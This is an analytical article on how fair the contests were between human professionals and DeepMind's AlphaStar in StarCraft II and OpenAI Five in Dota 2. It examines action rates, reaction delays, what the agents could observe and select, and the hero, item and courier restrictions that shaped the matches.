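By September 2019 players had posted dozens of replays of ladder games against opponents they believed to be AlphaStar. DeepMind had kept the agent's accounts anonymous, but it was easy to recognise afterwards. Lowko, a Dutch streamer, beat a strange opponent and then saw in the replay that it had never used a control group, although almost all players at that level do.

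Korzekwa looked at some of these replays, though less thoroughly than at the earlier games. The suspected AlphaStar peaked at about 380 APM, outside combat. This is above the 264 APM the new cap allowed, probably because Scelight counted some of the agent's actions more than once or included duplicates. But it is well below the speeds he had found in the fights against MaNa.

In October, Vinyals and colleagues published EPM figures for the final ladder version and for human players, this time using the game's own count. The table gives the average, the rate each side exceeded only 0.1% of the time, and the maximum.

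| Race | AlphaStar: average / 99.9% / maximum | Humans: average / 99.9% / maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 / 487 / 571 | 174 / 671 / 873 |
| Protoss | 187 / 503 / 587 | 165 / 739 / 1,814 |
| Zerg | 211 / 655 / 823 | 205 / 1,259 / 4,166 |

AlphaStar's average was now slightly higher than the human players', and its peaks were lower, the reverse of the pattern in January.

A human peak of 4,166 EPM, however, is 69 actions a second, which no one can reach by clicking. Korzekwa notes that a player can change the computer's settings so that a held key repeats more than 100 times a second, or 6,000 APM. The game's filter probably counts these repetitions because each one can have an effect, such as producing another soldier. Peak EPM therefore has some of the same problem as TLO's figure of 678, and AlphaStar's lower peak does not prove that it was slower than people in a fight. The replays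 are better evidence, since even the 380 APM that Korzekwa saw from AlphaStar outside combat was below the 400 to 450 he had been willing to credit to professionals in combat.

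## How quickly the agents reacted

An action cap doesn't limit how soon an agent responds to an event. An agent limited to 100 actions a minute can still take one of them a twentieth of a second after an enemy appears, and that action may decide a fight. David Choi of DeepMind, who helped design AlphaStar's interface, wrote in 2020 that researchers trying to show that their game agents are fair tend to focus on reaction times.

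Reaction time is the delay between an event in the game and the agent's first action in response. The agent receives the state of the game at intervals, so it first has to wait for its next observation. It then computes an action with its neural network and sends it to the game. Computing and sending always take about the same time, but the wait varies because an event can happen just before an observation or just after one.

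### OpenAI Five: from 80 to 217 milliseconds

OpenAI Five took an average of 82.5 milliseconds to react to an event in Dota 2, according to a calculation that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, made for The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* in June 2018. The program observed every fourth frame of the game, and each frame lasts 33 milliseconds. An event can happen on the observed frame, or one, two or three frames earlier, so the average wait is (0 + 1 + 2 + 3) / 4 = 1.5 frames. The program could respond on the next frame, which brings the average to 2.5 frames, or 82.5 milliseconds. By the same reasoning, the fastest reaction took one frame (33 milliseconds) and the slowest took four (133 milliseconds).

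The following month, in its rules for the Benchmark match of 5 August, OpenAI announced that it had raised the program's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds, which it described as much closer to human level. It said it had seen no evidence that gameplay had changed, because the program's strength came more from teamwork and coordination than from reflexes.

Berner and colleagues explain that in the final version, the game kept running for another four frames while the network computed an action, and the program submitted the action when the next observation arrived. This adds four frames to each of Brockman's cases, for a range of five to eight frames (167 to 267 milliseconds) and an average of 6.5 frames (217 milliseconds). OpenAI's "200 milliseconds" is probably this average, rounded.

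Berner and colleagues say OpenAI added the extra four frames for efficiency, so that the game and the network could run at the same time without holding each other up. The delay therefore saved computing power as well as making the contest fairer. Even so, the program could never react in less than 167 milliseconds.

OpenAI's remark about unchanged gameplay is harder to interpret, because the company published no comparison of the two versions. Reflexes may have mattered little, or 200 milliseconds may still have been fast enough to do everything that 80 had done. For example, players often try to interrupt an enemy hero by disabling it before its ability takes effect, and an interrupt only has to arrive in time. OpenAI could have told the two explanations apart by slowing the program's reactions further, to 400 or 500 milliseconds, and checking whether it began to miss interrupts and lose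 games.

The August match suggests that 200 milliseconds was still very fast. One of the human players picked Axe, a hero who fights at close range, and planned to teleport next to the enemy heroes and force them to attack him. According to Irpan, OpenAI Five hexed Axe the instant he came into range, every time. A hex turns a hero into a harmless creature for a few seconds, so the plan never worked. Irpan wrote that no one would expect people to do this consistently, and that reaction time came up among the first questions in the session after the match. (Irpan gives the program's stated reaction time as 250 milliseconds, not the 200 in OpenAI's rules.)

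After the match against OG in April 2019, Irpan thought the reactions looked more believable, like those of a player with very good mechanics, and that some plays looked extremely difficult but not impossible for a person. Irpan didn't know whether OpenAI had added more delay, but guessed that the program now waited a fixed time between choosing an action and carrying it out, which is close to the mechanism that Berner and colleagues describe. However, the published average reaction time had hardly changed since the previous summer. The difference between 200 and 217 milliseconds is half a frame, which no viewer could see. If the reactions did look more human, the cause was probably something else, such as the heroes in play or the kinds of fights that came up.

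### AlphaStar's average of 350 milliseconds

DeepMind reported that AlphaStar reacted with an average delay of 350 milliseconds in the December 2018 matches, which seems longer than a person's. David Silver explained the figure after the broadcast, saying that AlphaStar observed the game every 250 milliseconds on average, its network took about 50 milliseconds to compute an action, and communication with the game took another 50.

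This sum counts the whole gap between two observations as delay, as if every event happened just after the agent had looked. Suppose the agent looked exactly every 250 milliseconds and responded about 100 milliseconds after each look. Its slowest reaction would take about 350 milliseconds, for an event just after a look, and its fastest about 100, for an event just before one. If events happened at random moments, the average would be about 225 milliseconds.

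AlphaStar chose its own waits, so the real gaps were uneven. This lengthens an event's average wait, because more events fall into the long gaps. If half the gaps lasted 50 milliseconds and half lasted 450, the average gap would still be 250 milliseconds, but nine out of ten random events would fall into a long gap. The average wait would be 205 milliseconds and the average reaction time 305 milliseconds.

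But events that need a fast response happen mostly in battles rather than at random times, and in battles the agent had reason to choose short gaps. With 50-millisecond gaps, it would react in 125 milliseconds on average. So, as with APM, an agent could react very quickly in every battle and still have a slow average reaction time.

DeepMind published a histogram of AlphaStar's delays next to its chart of action rates. One viewer read the shortest delay as 67 milliseconds. Another estimated that almost a third of the delays were under 100 milliseconds and noticed that a few lasted about a second. If the 67 millisecond reading is right, Silver's figures for computing and communication must be rough averages, because they add up to 100 milliseconds.

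It is also unclear from what point DeepMind measured the delay. Its caption describes the delay as running from observation to action. If taken literally, this means the histogram leaves out the wait before the observation, and an action with a delay of 67 milliseconds could have come as much as 317 milliseconds after the event (67 + 250). The short delays therefore show that AlphaStar could respond very quickly to what it had just observed, but they don't prove that it reacted to events that fast. The viewer who pointed this out thought it an odd way to limit reaction time, because which events got a superhuman response depended on chance, and suggested letting the agent observe at regular intervals but delivering the information late. OpenAI Five's design has much the same effect.

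Viewers had different impressions of AlphaStar's reactions. One thought it sometimes looked like an excellent player with a lagging connection, because it failed to pull units back when it had plenty of time to save them. Long gaps between observations would produce this behavior. Irpan described a game in which MaNa built Dark Templars, which are invisible to an opponent without a detector. AlphaStar began building Observers, which reveal them, as soon as the first Dark Templars came within range. Irpan thought no person could have reacted so quickly.

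AlphaStar had an advantage here that the delay figures don't explain. A person has to notice a faint shimmer somewhere on the screen before reacting to it, while AlphaStar's data listed the unit. People spend much of their reaction time searching for information, and none of the agents' figures include that time.

DeepMind concluded that faster reactions did not explain AlphaStar's wins. Its evidence was that a version with a camera became almost as strong, but that experiment compared two ways of seeing the map and did not vary the reaction delay. MaNa said the matches made him realise how much his play relies on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions. A professional can't rely on those tactics against an opponent without human reactions, even if the opponent's speed never wins a fight outright.

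### The ladder version

Vinyals and colleagues report that the 2019 version of AlphaStar took about 110 milliseconds between observing a frame and executing an action, which their system diagram splits into delays of 80 and 30 milliseconds. The agent also chose how long to wait before its next observation. This wait averaged 370 milliseconds and could last several seconds, so the agent might react late to something unexpected. If it had observed the game exactly every 370 milliseconds, its reaction times would have ranged from 110 to 480 milliseconds and averaged 295.

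The same diagram shows a requested wait of about 200 milliseconds, and Vinyals and colleagues do not explain the difference. Perhaps 200 was typical and a few very long waits raised the average. In that case, many reactions would have taken between 110 and 310 milliseconds.

Vinyals and colleagues list these delays among the constraints they imposed on AlphaStar, but neither works like a rule. The 110 milliseconds came from the network connection and computing time. This delay was absent in training, and faster hardware would have shortened it. The agent chose how long to wait beyond that. DeepMind capped how often AlphaStar could act but published no minimum reaction time.

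TLO, a co-author of the 2019 paper, said the new version's control no longer felt superhuman. When he did several things at once, AlphaStar sometimes missed some of them. He attributed this to the limited camera, though long waits between observations would have a similar effect.

### Comparison with human reactions

The table compares the agents with people responding to a signal they expect. The AlphaStar averages are based on the assumption that observations are evenly spaced and events happen at random moments. The longest delay for December 2018 comes from a viewer's reading of the histogram.

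| | Fastest | Average | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, June 2018 | 33 ms | 83 ms | 133 ms |
| OpenAI Five, final version | 167 ms | 217 ms | 267 ms |
| AlphaStar, December 2018 | About 100 ms | 225 ms (DeepMind's figure: 350 ms) | About 1 second |
| AlphaStar on the ladder | About 110 ms | 295 ms | Several seconds |
| People, expected signal | About 140 ms | About 250 ms | Not reported |

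The human average, which Berner and colleagues use, comes from controlled experiments on visual reactions. They say reliable data on Dota 2 professionals are hard to find. The fastest human figure comes from Blur Busters' *Input Lag and the Limits of Human Reflex, Part 1*, which mentions a gamer who reported scoring around 140 milliseconds on a reaction test and regularly getting below 160. These self-reported scores from one person show roughly what may be possible with practice, not what professionals usually manage.

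Measured human reaction times also depend on where the measurement stops. Some experiments stop at the electrical signal in the muscle, which comes before any movement. Blur Busters notes that this leaves out part of the time a person needs to produce a useful response. A test that ends with a click is a better comparison for an agent, because the agent's delay runs until the game carries out its action.

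In a simple reaction test, people know what will appear and have only one response to make, with a finger already on the button. Psychologists distinguish this from choice reaction, in which any of several signals may appear and each needs a different response. Choice reactions are slower, and under Hick's law, each doubling of the number of equally likely options adds about the same amount of time.

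A team fight in Dota 2 is usually much closer to choice reaction. Ten heroes may be using their abilities within a few seconds, and a player has to notice the one that matters, decide whether to respond or leave it to a teammate, pick an ability and put the cursor on the target. Berner and colleagues accept that 250 milliseconds probably underestimates human reaction time in a real game. OpenAI Five's average of 217 milliseconds is therefore close to a human's only in the easiest case. Its reaction time did not change with the state of the game, so a crowded fight slowed only its opponents.

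Some moments in a fight resemble the simple test. A player who expects Axe to teleport in can hold the hex ready and watch for him, so 250 milliseconds is a reasonable benchmark in that case. A good player could sometimes do what OpenAI Five did in August 2018. But someone watching for Axe pays less attention to everything else, and no one can keep that up for a whole game. OpenAI Five could respond to Axe every time without neglecting the other heroes.

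A limit in milliseconds does not account for this kind of reliability. A more direct test would count how often professionals stop such an attack in recorded tournament games and compare that with the program's success rate. OpenAI could then have lengthened the delay, or varied it at random, until the two rates were similar.

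## What the agents could see and select

A StarCraft II player has to act to get almost any information. The player moves the camera to see how a distant fight is going, and clicks on an enemy soldier to read its armour upgrades in a panel at the bottom of the screen. The overview map shows units as dots, but not what they are or how badly they are hurt. Each look takes time, and things can go wrong elsewhere in the meantime. Good players exploit this by attacking in two places at once.

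### The raw interface

In December 2018, AlphaStar played through a raw interface. The game sent it a list of every unit on the map that wasn't hidden by fog of war, with each unit's position, health and other attributes. DeepMind compared this to playing with a zoomed-out view, but that somewhat understates the advantage, because a person with that view would still have to find a wounded unit among the others and click on it. Vinyals said the team had relaxed the agent's view mostly to save computation, since games with camera moves take many more steps.

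Besides saving actions, the full view made it easier to fight in several places at once. Korzekwa thinks AlphaStar used this to great effect in its five wins against MaNa. In the fourth game, it attacked with three groups of stalkers (mobile units that shoot from a distance) in a battle that stretched over three screens. A person making the same attack could watch only one group at a time. Korzekwa also asked friends and colleagues for their impressions in an informal survey. Camera control and peak APM came out as the two most important factors in the result against MaNa, based on 20 usable replies.

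DeepMind defended AlphaStar by saying that it behaved as if it had limited attention. By DeepMind's analysis, the agents "switched context" about 30 times a minute, much like MaNa and TLO. DeepMind did not explain how it defined a switch, but presumably it counted how often the agent's commands jumped from one part of the map to another.

The figure of 30 switches a minute may describe only where AlphaStar acted, not what it could see. AlphaStar observed the game every 250 milliseconds on average, so it received about eight complete updates of the whole visible map in the two seconds between switches. MaNa saw one screen of the map at a time, plus dots on the minimap. AlphaStar may have switched about as often as human players because it learned from their games, in which players tend to give several orders in one place before moving the camera. It could have copied that rhythm without needing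 it. The figure is also an average over whole games, so AlphaStar could have switched much faster during a battle on three fronts.

### Cloaked units

A cloaked unit such as a Dark Templar appears only as a faint shimmer to an opponent without a detector. The opponent can't target it, but area attacks can still damage it. Vinyals said the agents at first received no sign of the shimmer. The team later added a feature that switches on for any position with a cloaked unit. Vinyals did not say when, so it is unclear which of the December agents had it.

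AlphaStar could notice a cloaked unit but still needed a detector before it could attack it, so some viewers overstated the case when they thought cloaking was nearly useless against the agent. Noticing the unit was still valuable, because a player who knows that a cloaked unit is coming can build a detector before the attack arrives. A person gets that warning only by looking at the right part of the map, while AlphaStar with the raw interface would have been looking at every part at once.

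One viewer argued that listing cloaked units for the agent was fair as long as the list covered only what was on the screen, since a perfect human player would notice every cloaked unit's shimmer there. DeepMind's 2019 interface followed this rule. Vinyals and colleagues report that it listed an opponent's cloaked units only when they were inside the agent's camera view. The agent still couldn't overlook them within that view.

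### The camera prototype and its loss to MaNa

After the December matches DeepMind trained two new agents against the existing league, one with the raw interface and one with a camera interface. According to DeepMind, the second agent perceived only what was on the screen and could aim its actions only at places on the screen. (Vinyals added a qualification: with either interface, the agent received a list of what it had built.)

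After seven days of training, the camera agent was almost as strong as the other agent. Its Match Making Rating (MMR) exceeded 7,000 on DeepMind's internal leaderboard. MMR is Blizzard's estimate of a player's skill and works much like a chess rating. DeepMind took this result as evidence that AlphaStar had won the December games by making better decisions.

The prototype's internal leaderboard figure of 7,000 looks too high as an estimate of how it would have done against people. The Protoss agent that played on the European ladder later that year had trained for 44 days, and Vinyals and colleagues put its MMR at 6,275. Part of the gap must come from the harder conditions, because the ladder agent had a stricter action cap and had to play on several maps and against all three races.

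MaNa won the live game against the prototype, although AlphaStar's early raids put it ahead in income and army size. MaNa then loaded immortals, slow and powerful ground units, into a flying transport called a warp prism and sent it to AlphaStar's base. AlphaStar marched its entire army home to deal with them. MaNa pulled the prism out of reach, waited for the army to leave and sent the prism in again. He did this repeatedly, and AlphaStar never used its larger army to attack. MaNa used the time to upgrade his weapons and build an army suited to beating AlphaStar's mostly basic units. Viewers pointed out that a single phoenix, a flying fighter, could have dealt with the prism, but AlphaStar kept building oracles, which can't shoot at flying units.

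The loss alone is weak evidence about the agent's strength. Under the rating model that Vinyals and colleagues used for the ladder, the probability of winning is Φ(d/568), where d is the difference in MMR and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They estimated TLO's rating at 6,334. A player with a true rating of 7,000 would beat TLO with probability Φ(666/568), or about 88%, and lose about one game in eight. MaNa ranked higher than TLO, so a single loss to him would be even less surprising. The way AlphaStar lost is more informative, because a strong human player would not have fallen for the same trick repeatedly.

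Korzekwa considers three explanations: the agent could not cope with the camera, it had not trained for long enough, or all the agents had flaws of this kind and MaNa needed six games to find one. He leans towards the first two but finds the third hard to dismiss.

In support of the camera explanation, Korzekwa observed that the prototype seemed worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to split its army. It had to remember what was happening elsewhere, while the earlier agents could see it. One viewer objected that AlphaStar can't have missed the attacks, since it reacted to the prism every time. That is right, but the camera could still have mattered, because sending half the army home and attacking with the other half means managing two places through one screen. An agent that finds this hard may usually do better by keeping its army together. The camera could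 therefore explain why the whole army went home, but it explains less well why AlphaStar built no phoenix.

The prototype had trained for seven days, as long as the agents that beat TLO. Korzekwa calculated from DeepMind's chart that those agents lost 94% of their games against the ones that later beat MaNa. But the comparison may be misleading, because the prototype trained against a league that was already strong, and its internal rating was at least as high as the ratings DeepMind gave the agents that beat MaNa. If those ratings are reliable, a lack of training explains little of the prototype's loss.

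The third explanation has more support than Korzekwa's ordering suggests. TLO said that the agents he had seen so far often pulled back a large part of their army to deal with a small raid, and that they were worse at multitasking than he had expected. If he had the December replays in mind as well as the live game, agents had this habit before the camera was introduced. Korzekwa also found that the ladder agents behaved in related ways months later. They walled themselves into their own base, crowded into dangerous bottlenecks and kept to a plan that was failing. Those agents also had a camera, but they had trained for much longer than a week.

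Silver said it was hard to know whether the weakness came from the camera, the shorter training, different opponents in training or something else. DeepMind could have tested the camera's role by having MaNa try the same raids on a second agent, which it had trained for the same seven days with the raw interface. If that agent had also pulled its army back to its base every time, the camera would not have been the cause.

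### What the 2019 camera restricted

DeepMind gave AlphaStar a camera again for the ladder, and Vinyals and colleagues described it in enough detail to compare it with a human player's. The agent still received a list of units from all over the map, but without some of the information about distant enemies.

| | Person | AlphaStar on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy units off screen, outside the fog | Dots on the overview map | Owner, type and position of each unit |
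| Enemy units on screen | Visible at a glance, details after a click | Full attributes at once |
| Cloaked enemy units | A shimmer, if on screen and noticed | Listed if on screen |
| Selecting its own units | On screen, or through saved control groups | Any set of units, anywhere |
| Aiming at a place off screen | A rough click on the overview map | A point on a 256 × 256 grid |
| Aiming at an enemy unit | On screen | On screen |
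| Placing a building | On screen | On screen |

The camera limited what AlphaStar knew about enemy units and which ones it could attack. If a group of enemies approached an undefended base, the agent immediately knew their number and type, but it had to move the camera there to learn their health or order an attack on one of them. A person who saw the dots on the minimap would have to move the camera just to find out what was coming.

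AlphaStar faced much looser restrictions on its own army. The limits that Vinyals and colleagues describe apply to the opponent's units, so the agent apparently knew the health of all its own units at all times. It could select any of them and send them anywhere without moving the camera. A person can do something similar with control groups, but only if they saved the groups in advance. According to DeepMind's description, the January prototype could not target locations off screen, so the ladder version was more permissive in this respect.

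The grid covered the whole map evenly, so AlphaStar aimed more accurately than a person at places off screen but less accurately at places on screen, where a person can position the cursor precisely.

For units on screen, the agent also received facts that people have to work out or remember. Vinyals and colleagues mention enemy units' armour upgrades, the time until a unit can attack again, and units hidden behind others.

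Vinyals and colleagues argue that AlphaStar did not seem to exploit its extra abilities in practice, because it had learned from human games, and they cite TLO's view that it played fairly. But Lowko's opponent on the ladder never used a control group, which makes sense if the agent could select units directly, and it must have used that ability all the time. Vinyals and colleagues can reasonably claim only that the agent rarely picked combinations of units that a person couldn't have picked, and they published no count that would show this.

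To test how much the camera weakened its agents, DeepMind trained some only by imitation and had them play Elite, one of the game's built-in opponents. These agents won 87% of games with the camera and 96% without it, a difference of about 220 points on the Elo scale used in chess.

This shows that the full view helped agents at that stage. It doesn't show how much it helped in the matches against TLO and MaNa, because those agents had gone through reinforcement learning and were far too strong for games against Elite to measure. The January comparison, in which the camera agent nearly caught up, suggests that further training can recover much of the loss. But the raw-interface agent may have been better in ways the leaderboard didn't capture, such as defending against a person who attacks in two places.

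### What OpenAI Five saw

OpenAI Five had no camera in any version. Every fourth frame, each hero's network received about 16,000 values describing the game (OpenAI had given the figure as 20,000 in June 2018). These values were 1,200 labels, such as the type of a unit, and 14,534 numbers and yes-or-no facts. Most of them described up to 189 units, including the ten heroes, the small soldiers, the buildings and the wards, which players place to watch part of the map.

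The appendix by Berner and colleagues lists the data the network received about each unit, including its position, attack damage and movement speed, and its health over the last 16 observations. The network also received the exact distance from its own hero to each unit and the time until an incoming projectile would hit, both of which people judge by eye. When an enemy hero disappeared into the fog, the network kept receiving the last observation of that hero and the time since the sighting, so it did not need its own memory of where enemy heroes had been.

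Dota 2 players can look up much of this, but *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) points out that they would have to click on units one at a time to read their health and attack values. After OpenAI's first announcement, Irpan (2018) wrote that the agent could observe the game far better than any human. The Register noted that the bots saw the whole map at once and could calculate the exact range of their attacks. When OpenAI Five hexed Axe in August 2018, it reacted quickly, but it also knew exactly when Axe had come into range, while a person would have had to estimate the distance.

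Matthew Gault of Motherboard made the strongest criticism, attributing the August wins to restrictions on the game and an "inhuman advantage", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Beating Humans At 'Dota 2' Because It's Basically Cheating*. He wrote that OpenAI Five played like a whole team "with programmable mice and telepathy". Tournaments had disqualified human players for using mice programmed to carry out several actions at once.

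OpenAI Five's five networks could not send each other messages, but they were copies of one network and received almost the same data. Each could in effect act on the same information as the others, so the result was similar to telepathy. Human teammates also share vision, but one may be looking elsewhere and need to be told what is happening.

In reply, Berner and colleagues at OpenAI say they took care that everything the model received was also available to human players. They concede that the model saw it all at every step while people have to click for it, but they do not believe this biased the comparison significantly. They chose this design because they wanted to study planning rather than vision, and because drawing every frame of every training game as an image would have required many times more computation.

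The data also left out some things that people can see. Until shortly before June 2018, it did not include shrapnel zones, areas where one hero's projectiles rain down. OpenAI Five learned to walk out of these zones when its health began to fall, but it couldn't avoid walking into them.

OpenAI Five did not see through the fog of war, so it did not cheat in the strict sense. But its information was "available to a human" only in a broad sense. For a few items, such as whether an enemy was attacking the hero, Berner and colleagues used scripts to estimate facts that the screen doesn't show directly. A human player's hero would also be killed before the player could collect even a small part of the 16,000 values.

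OpenAI published no experiment to support its belief that the difference was insignificant. The closest evidence is DeepMind's test with the Elite opponent, in which the wider view did help. It probably helps less in Dota 2, where players control one hero and can keep the camera near it most of the time. OpenAI could have checked by hiding the details of any unit that was neither near the hero nor recently clicked on, and counting how many more games the program lost.

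### Clicks and pixels

AlphaStar selected units by their identifiers and OpenAI Five chose its target from the list of 189, so neither agent used a mouse. They could still choose the wrong target, but they couldn't misclick and hit the unit next to it. For a person, picking four wounded stalkers out of a tight group of twenty is mostly a matter of hand-eye coordination, whereas AlphaStar only had to decide which four to pick.

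Viewers saw AlphaStar give orders that looked like misclicks. Vinyals thought it might have picked these up from human games, along with its spam clicking. If so, they were habits and, unlike a person's slips, would not have become more frequent under pressure.

When OpenAI Five aimed at a place on the ground, it could only choose one of 81 points on a nine-by-nine grid around its own hero or another unit, whereas a person can click anywhere. Berner and colleagues mention that the program had trouble with the geometry of Fissure, an ability of the hero Earthshaker, and the coarse grid may be part of the reason.

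Both programs also received information about the game as lists and arrays, even when AlphaStar had a camera, so they never had to recognise a unit from its picture. Critics often propose that agents should learn from the pixels on the screen, and some would even have them view a monitor through a camera. Canaan and colleagues doubt that pixels alone would make the contest equal, because a program could still measure distances better than a person, while people would still be better at recognising a coin or a fire at first sight. They also think that requiring pixels would delay research on games until computer vision was solved.

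In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers when a program that received only video of the screen would beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time. The median respondent gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2021. AlphaStar's wins did not count towards that forecast because it did not receive video of the screen.

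## Limits on heroes, items, races and maps

A ban on a hero, an item or a map favours whichever side has trained on the reduced game, even though it applies to both sides and so looks fairer than an action cap or a reaction delay, which applies only to the program. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 with the few heroes it would meet in its matches. Professionals had spent their careers on a game with more than 100 heroes, and much of what they knew concerned heroes that neither team could pick.

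Professionals also had little reason to study the 17-hero game. After OpenAI Five beat OG in April 2019, a commenter in a forum thread opened by the pseudonymous AI writer gwern pointed out that prize tournaments use the full set of heroes, so hardly anyone would practise with only 17. OG's captain, N0tail, thought practice would help. In an interview that Irpan quotes, he said OG would surely win at least one game out of five, and would win very reliably if it could play 50.

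### OpenAI Five's restrictions from June 2018 to April 2019

In June 2018 both teams had to play the same five heroes: Necrophos, Sniper, Viper, Crystal Maiden and Lich. A mirror match like this prevents either side from gaining an advantage through its choice of heroes. It also removes the draft, in which teams take turns picking heroes that work well together or counter the enemy's. Inverse compared the humans' position to playing with one hand tied behind their back.

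The June rules also banned several other parts of the game:

- wards
- Roshan, a powerful monster that drops an item allowing a hero to revive after death
- invisibility
- Scan, which tells a team whether enemy heroes are in a chosen area
- summons and illusions, which are extra creatures or copies of a hero that a player controls
- six items: Divine Rapier (a powerful weapon that falls to the ground when its owner dies), Bottle (a refillable source of health), Boots of Travel (for teleporting), Quelling Blade (for killing the small soldiers), Tome of Knowledge (for experience) and Infused Raindrop (for protection against magic)

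Each hero also had its own courier, a unit that carries items from the shop. The couriers were invulnerable, so OpenAI needed a further rule against using them to scout or absorb enemy attacks.

For the Benchmark in August, OpenAI increased the pool to 18 heroes and lifted the bans on wards, Roshan, invisibility and the last four items. It also announced slower reactions for the program. At The International later that month, each team had one courier, which the enemy could kill.

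Reports differ on whether Bottle was allowed at The International. The Register listed it among the newly allowed items, while Synced's *Revenge of the Nerds! Humans Beat Bots at Dota 2 International* (2018) said it was still banned. Synced is probably right, because Berner and colleagues report that Bottle was added to the program's training on 12 October, after the tournament. Divine Rapier was added on 28 November.

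| Match | Heroes | Couriers per team | Still banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018, amateur teams | The same five for both teams | Five, invulnerable | Wards, Roshan, invisibility, Scan, summons, illusions, six items |
| 5 August 2018, Benchmark | 18 | Five, invulnerable | Scan, summons, illusions, Divine Rapier, Bottle |
| 22–23 August 2018, The International | 18, in lineups set beforehand | One, mortal | Illusions, Divine Rapier, Bottle and probably the rest of the Benchmark list |
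| 13 April 2019, OG | 17 of 117 | One, mortal | Summons and illusions |

OpenAI said in June 2018 that most of these restrictions came from parts of the game it had not yet integrated. Berner and colleagues left out items that let a player control several units because supporting them would have made the system more complicated. OpenAI said it removed Lich from the hero pool because a game update had changed his abilities significantly. The Register reported that the lineups at The International were set in advance to save time.

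OpenAI also chose the hero pool partly to suit its program. In April 2019, nadipity, an OpenAI team member answering players' questions on Reddit, said the team began with the heroes it thought easiest for the AI to learn, such as those with ranged attacks and straightforward abilities. It later added some that fight at close range, for balance. This was a sensible way to build the system, but it meant that both teams were limited to heroes selected partly because they were easy for the program.

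### How the couriers shaped OpenAI Five's style

The courier rule shows that a restriction made for convenience can produce what looks like a strategy. In a normal game, a badly hurt hero usually has to abandon an attack to heal. The team's courier can bring healing items, but five heroes share it, and the enemy may kill it on the way.

In the Benchmark, each hero had its own invulnerable courier, so a wounded hero could receive a healing item at the front, use it and keep attacking. For the first part of the game, OpenAI's scripts also bought a new healing item whenever a hero used one up.

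OpenAI said that the extra couriers led the program to develop its "signature high-pressure playstyle", in which the heroes constantly attacked towards the enemy base. The human team also had five couriers, but its members had learned when to attack and when to retreat in a game with only one. Part of the program's boldness at the Benchmark therefore came from the extra couriers, though viewers could easily have thought it had discovered a bolder way to play Dota 2.

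OpenAI Five began training with a single courier on 18 August, four days before its first match at The International. In that match it seemed less aggressive and went for Roshan twice, sacrificing part of its base, according to comments by the games researcher Mike Cook that gwern summarised. The Register (2018) reported that its heroes lingered outside Roshan's lair and cast powerful spells with few or no enemies nearby. OpenAI Five still killed more heroes than paiN Gaming (45 to 41, by Synced's count), but it kept losing towers and lost the game. In the second match it lost two towers while fighting Roshan, The Register reported.

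Jonathan Raiman of OpenAI speculated to Synced that the program might not have fully adapted to the new courier rule. After the second loss, OpenAI wrote that the change was not responsible. Team Secret's 2–1 win over the program on 9 August, with all five couriers still in place, supports OpenAI's view. Team Secret won games of 49 and 39 minutes, so a top team could already survive the early attacks and win later.

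But four days is a short time to unlearn a style developed over many weeks, and the team also made other changes. It moved to a new version of Dota 2 on 17 August, and the next day it removed some inputs that Berner and colleagues call "cheating" observations. It was also adjusting the learning rate, which controls how much each round of training changes the network, by hand and under time pressure. With so many changes, no one can say how much of the new behaviour, or of the losses, came from the courier.

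The couriers also can't fully explain the attacking style, because OpenAI Five kept much of it after eight months with a single courier. It still made constant, intense pushes against OG, according to gwern's notes on the commentary. Berner and colleagues say the final version relied heavily on large group battles, though it avoided fights and gathered resources when it was behind. At one stage of the project, the agents had also come to prefer moving as a group of five and fighting whoever they met, because this brought quick rewards.

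### Changing the rules without starting again

OpenAI could change the courier rule so close to a match because it had a method for transferring a trained agent to a changed game, which Berner and colleagues call surgery. Suppose one layer of the network multiplies its inputs x by a matrix of weights W, giving Wx. A new item adds inputs x′. The team widened the matrix to [W 0], so the layer computed Wx + 0x′, which equals Wx. The agent therefore played exactly as before at first, and training could then change the zeros if the new inputs proved useful.

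Changes to the rules themselves are harder, because the old behaviour may be wrong for the new game. Where possible, the team phased them in, slowly raising the share of training games that used the new rules from zero to all. It learned to do this from buyback, a payment that immediately revives a dead hero. A script had controlled buyback until the team handed the decision to the network in all games at once. The network used buyback worse than the script had, and the agents began changing their whole strategy to suit games in which everyone misused it.

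The team performed more than twenty surgeries in ten months. Berner and colleagues roughly estimate that starting again after each one would have taken 40 months. The team also needed surgery to keep up with Valve's updates, and adopted the last one eight days before the match against OG.

After the OG match, the team trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch under the final rules. Rerun used about a fifth as much computing power as OpenAI Five and won over 98% of its games against the final version. The agent that beat the world champions was therefore much weaker than the same methods could produce. Habits left over from earlier rules may be one reason, though Berner and colleagues did not establish the cause.

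Rerun never trained with five couriers, so if it attacked as constantly as OpenAI Five did, the old courier rule can't be what kept that style going. Berner and colleagues report Rerun's strength but do not describe how it played.

A single item, Divine Rapier, also disrupted Rerun's training. Rerun's skill fell once its heroes began to use the item, but kept improving when the item was banned. Berner and colleagues suspect that because this very valuable item can pass to the enemy, it made rewards too unpredictable to learn from. The original agent, which encountered the item only late in training, did not have this problem.

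### The draft and the audience's choice of heroes

For the Benchmark, OpenAI gave its program a way to draft heroes. The network already estimated its chance of winning throughout a game. OpenAI calculated this estimate for the first frame of a game with every possible pair of lineups, about 11 million for 18 heroes. A search then found the pick that gave the program the highest estimated chance of winning, assuming the opponent replied as well as possible.

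After the first draft, OpenAI Five estimated a 95% chance of winning, although human observers thought the teams looked about even. It estimated 76.2% after the second draft, and it won both games.

The network learned to make these estimates from games against itself, so they assume two equally skilled teams. If the estimates were accurate, and if the humans had played their heroes as well as OpenAI Five, the lineups alone would have given the program a 72% chance of winning both games (0.95 × 0.762). The human players knew how to draft from a pool of more than 100 heroes, and that experience may have misled them when most of the usual counters to a pick were missing.

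VentureBeat reported that the live audience and stream viewers chose OpenAI Five's heroes for the third game and deliberately gave it a bad lineup. The program estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before the game began. The estimate reached 17% at one point, but the humans won after almost 36 minutes. Viewers on a machine-learning forum said the program seemed to have no coherent plan in the middle and late stages.

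The result suggests that a bad enough draft could outweigh the program's fast reactions, complete information and close coordination. But it is only one game, and a professional team might have lost with those heroes too. Replaying the same lineups with the sides swapped would be a fairer test of how much the draft mattered.

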